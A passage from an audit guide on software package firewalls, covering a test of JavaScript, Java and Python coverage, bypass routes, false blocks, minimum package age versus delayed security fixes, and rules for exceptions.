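The invoice company tells the auditor that its firewall screens all packages, and its log contains 37 blocks between 1 September and 29 November 2026. The auditor runs the test on 30 November:

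| | JavaScript | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted package | Arrives, logged | Arrives, logged | Arrives, not logged |
| Forbidden package | Refused, logged | Refused, logged | Arrives, not logged |
| Direct request to the registry | Refused | Arrives | Arrives |
| New package versions found in the firewall's log | 412 of 418 | 96 of 131 | 0 of 73 |
| Blocks in the period | 31 | 6 | 0 |
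| Conclusion | Covered | Covered, but easy to bypass | Uncovered |

The six missing JavaScript versions are variants for an operating system that the company doesn't use. The 35 missing Java versions came through the build pipeline, whose settings list the public registry ahead of the firewall.

For Python, nobody had configured the laptops to use the firewall. The absence of blocks would not have revealed this, because there was about a 16% chance that none of the 73 packages was a known-vulnerable version, in which case even a working firewall would have blocked nothing. The comparison and the test both show the gap. The auditor records exceptions for Python and for the open Java route, and the company should check the 73 Python versions and 35 Java versions against its policy. If any of them is malicious, every credential on the affected machines may have been stolen.

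### False blocks and late security fixes

A strict policy will sometimes block packages that developers need. If this happens often, they may start copying code by hand or looking for a way around the firewall. The auditor can use the exceptions the company granted to estimate how often the policy blocks needed packages. If the company later allowed nine of the 37 blocked requests (24%), its rules may be too broad, or its staff may be approving requests too easily. The reasons given for the nine exceptions should show which explanation is right.

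A more serious drawback of a minimum age is that it also delays security fixes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt a release that fixed a vulnerability. The median was 110.6 days for projects with no sign of the update tool Dependabot and 10.4 days for projects that had configured it for regular version updates. A 30-day minimum would make little difference to most projects in the first group but would nearly triple the median delay in the second.

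A shorter minimum package age would delay security fixes less. One day would have been enough to block the Nx attack, but other malware may take longer to find. A minimum of a few days with a fast route for security fixes seems a better compromise than 30 days without one.

The fast route needs its own rule, such as letting a new release through early if a public vulnerability database lists it as the fix for a version the company uses. The release notes or the agent's explanation shouldn't be enough, because an attacker who has hijacked a package can describe the malicious version as an urgent fix.

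Each exception should cover one exact version, and the approver shouldn't be the requester. An exception to a minimum-age rule can expire on the day the release becomes old enough to pass normally. An exception that permits every future version of a package because of one broken build should concern the auditor, since it would also admit a hijacked release. The auditor should request an otherwise blocked package whose exception has expired to check that the firewall refuses it again.

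Companies should also check that their controls don't conflict. YUL requires the latest release, while a minimum-age rule blocks that release for its first few days, so an agent subject to both could be left with no acceptable version. During the Nx attack, a tool like YUL would probably have rejected the last safe version and recommended a malicious one. The two controls can work together if the tool recommends the newest release that is old enough to pass the firewall.
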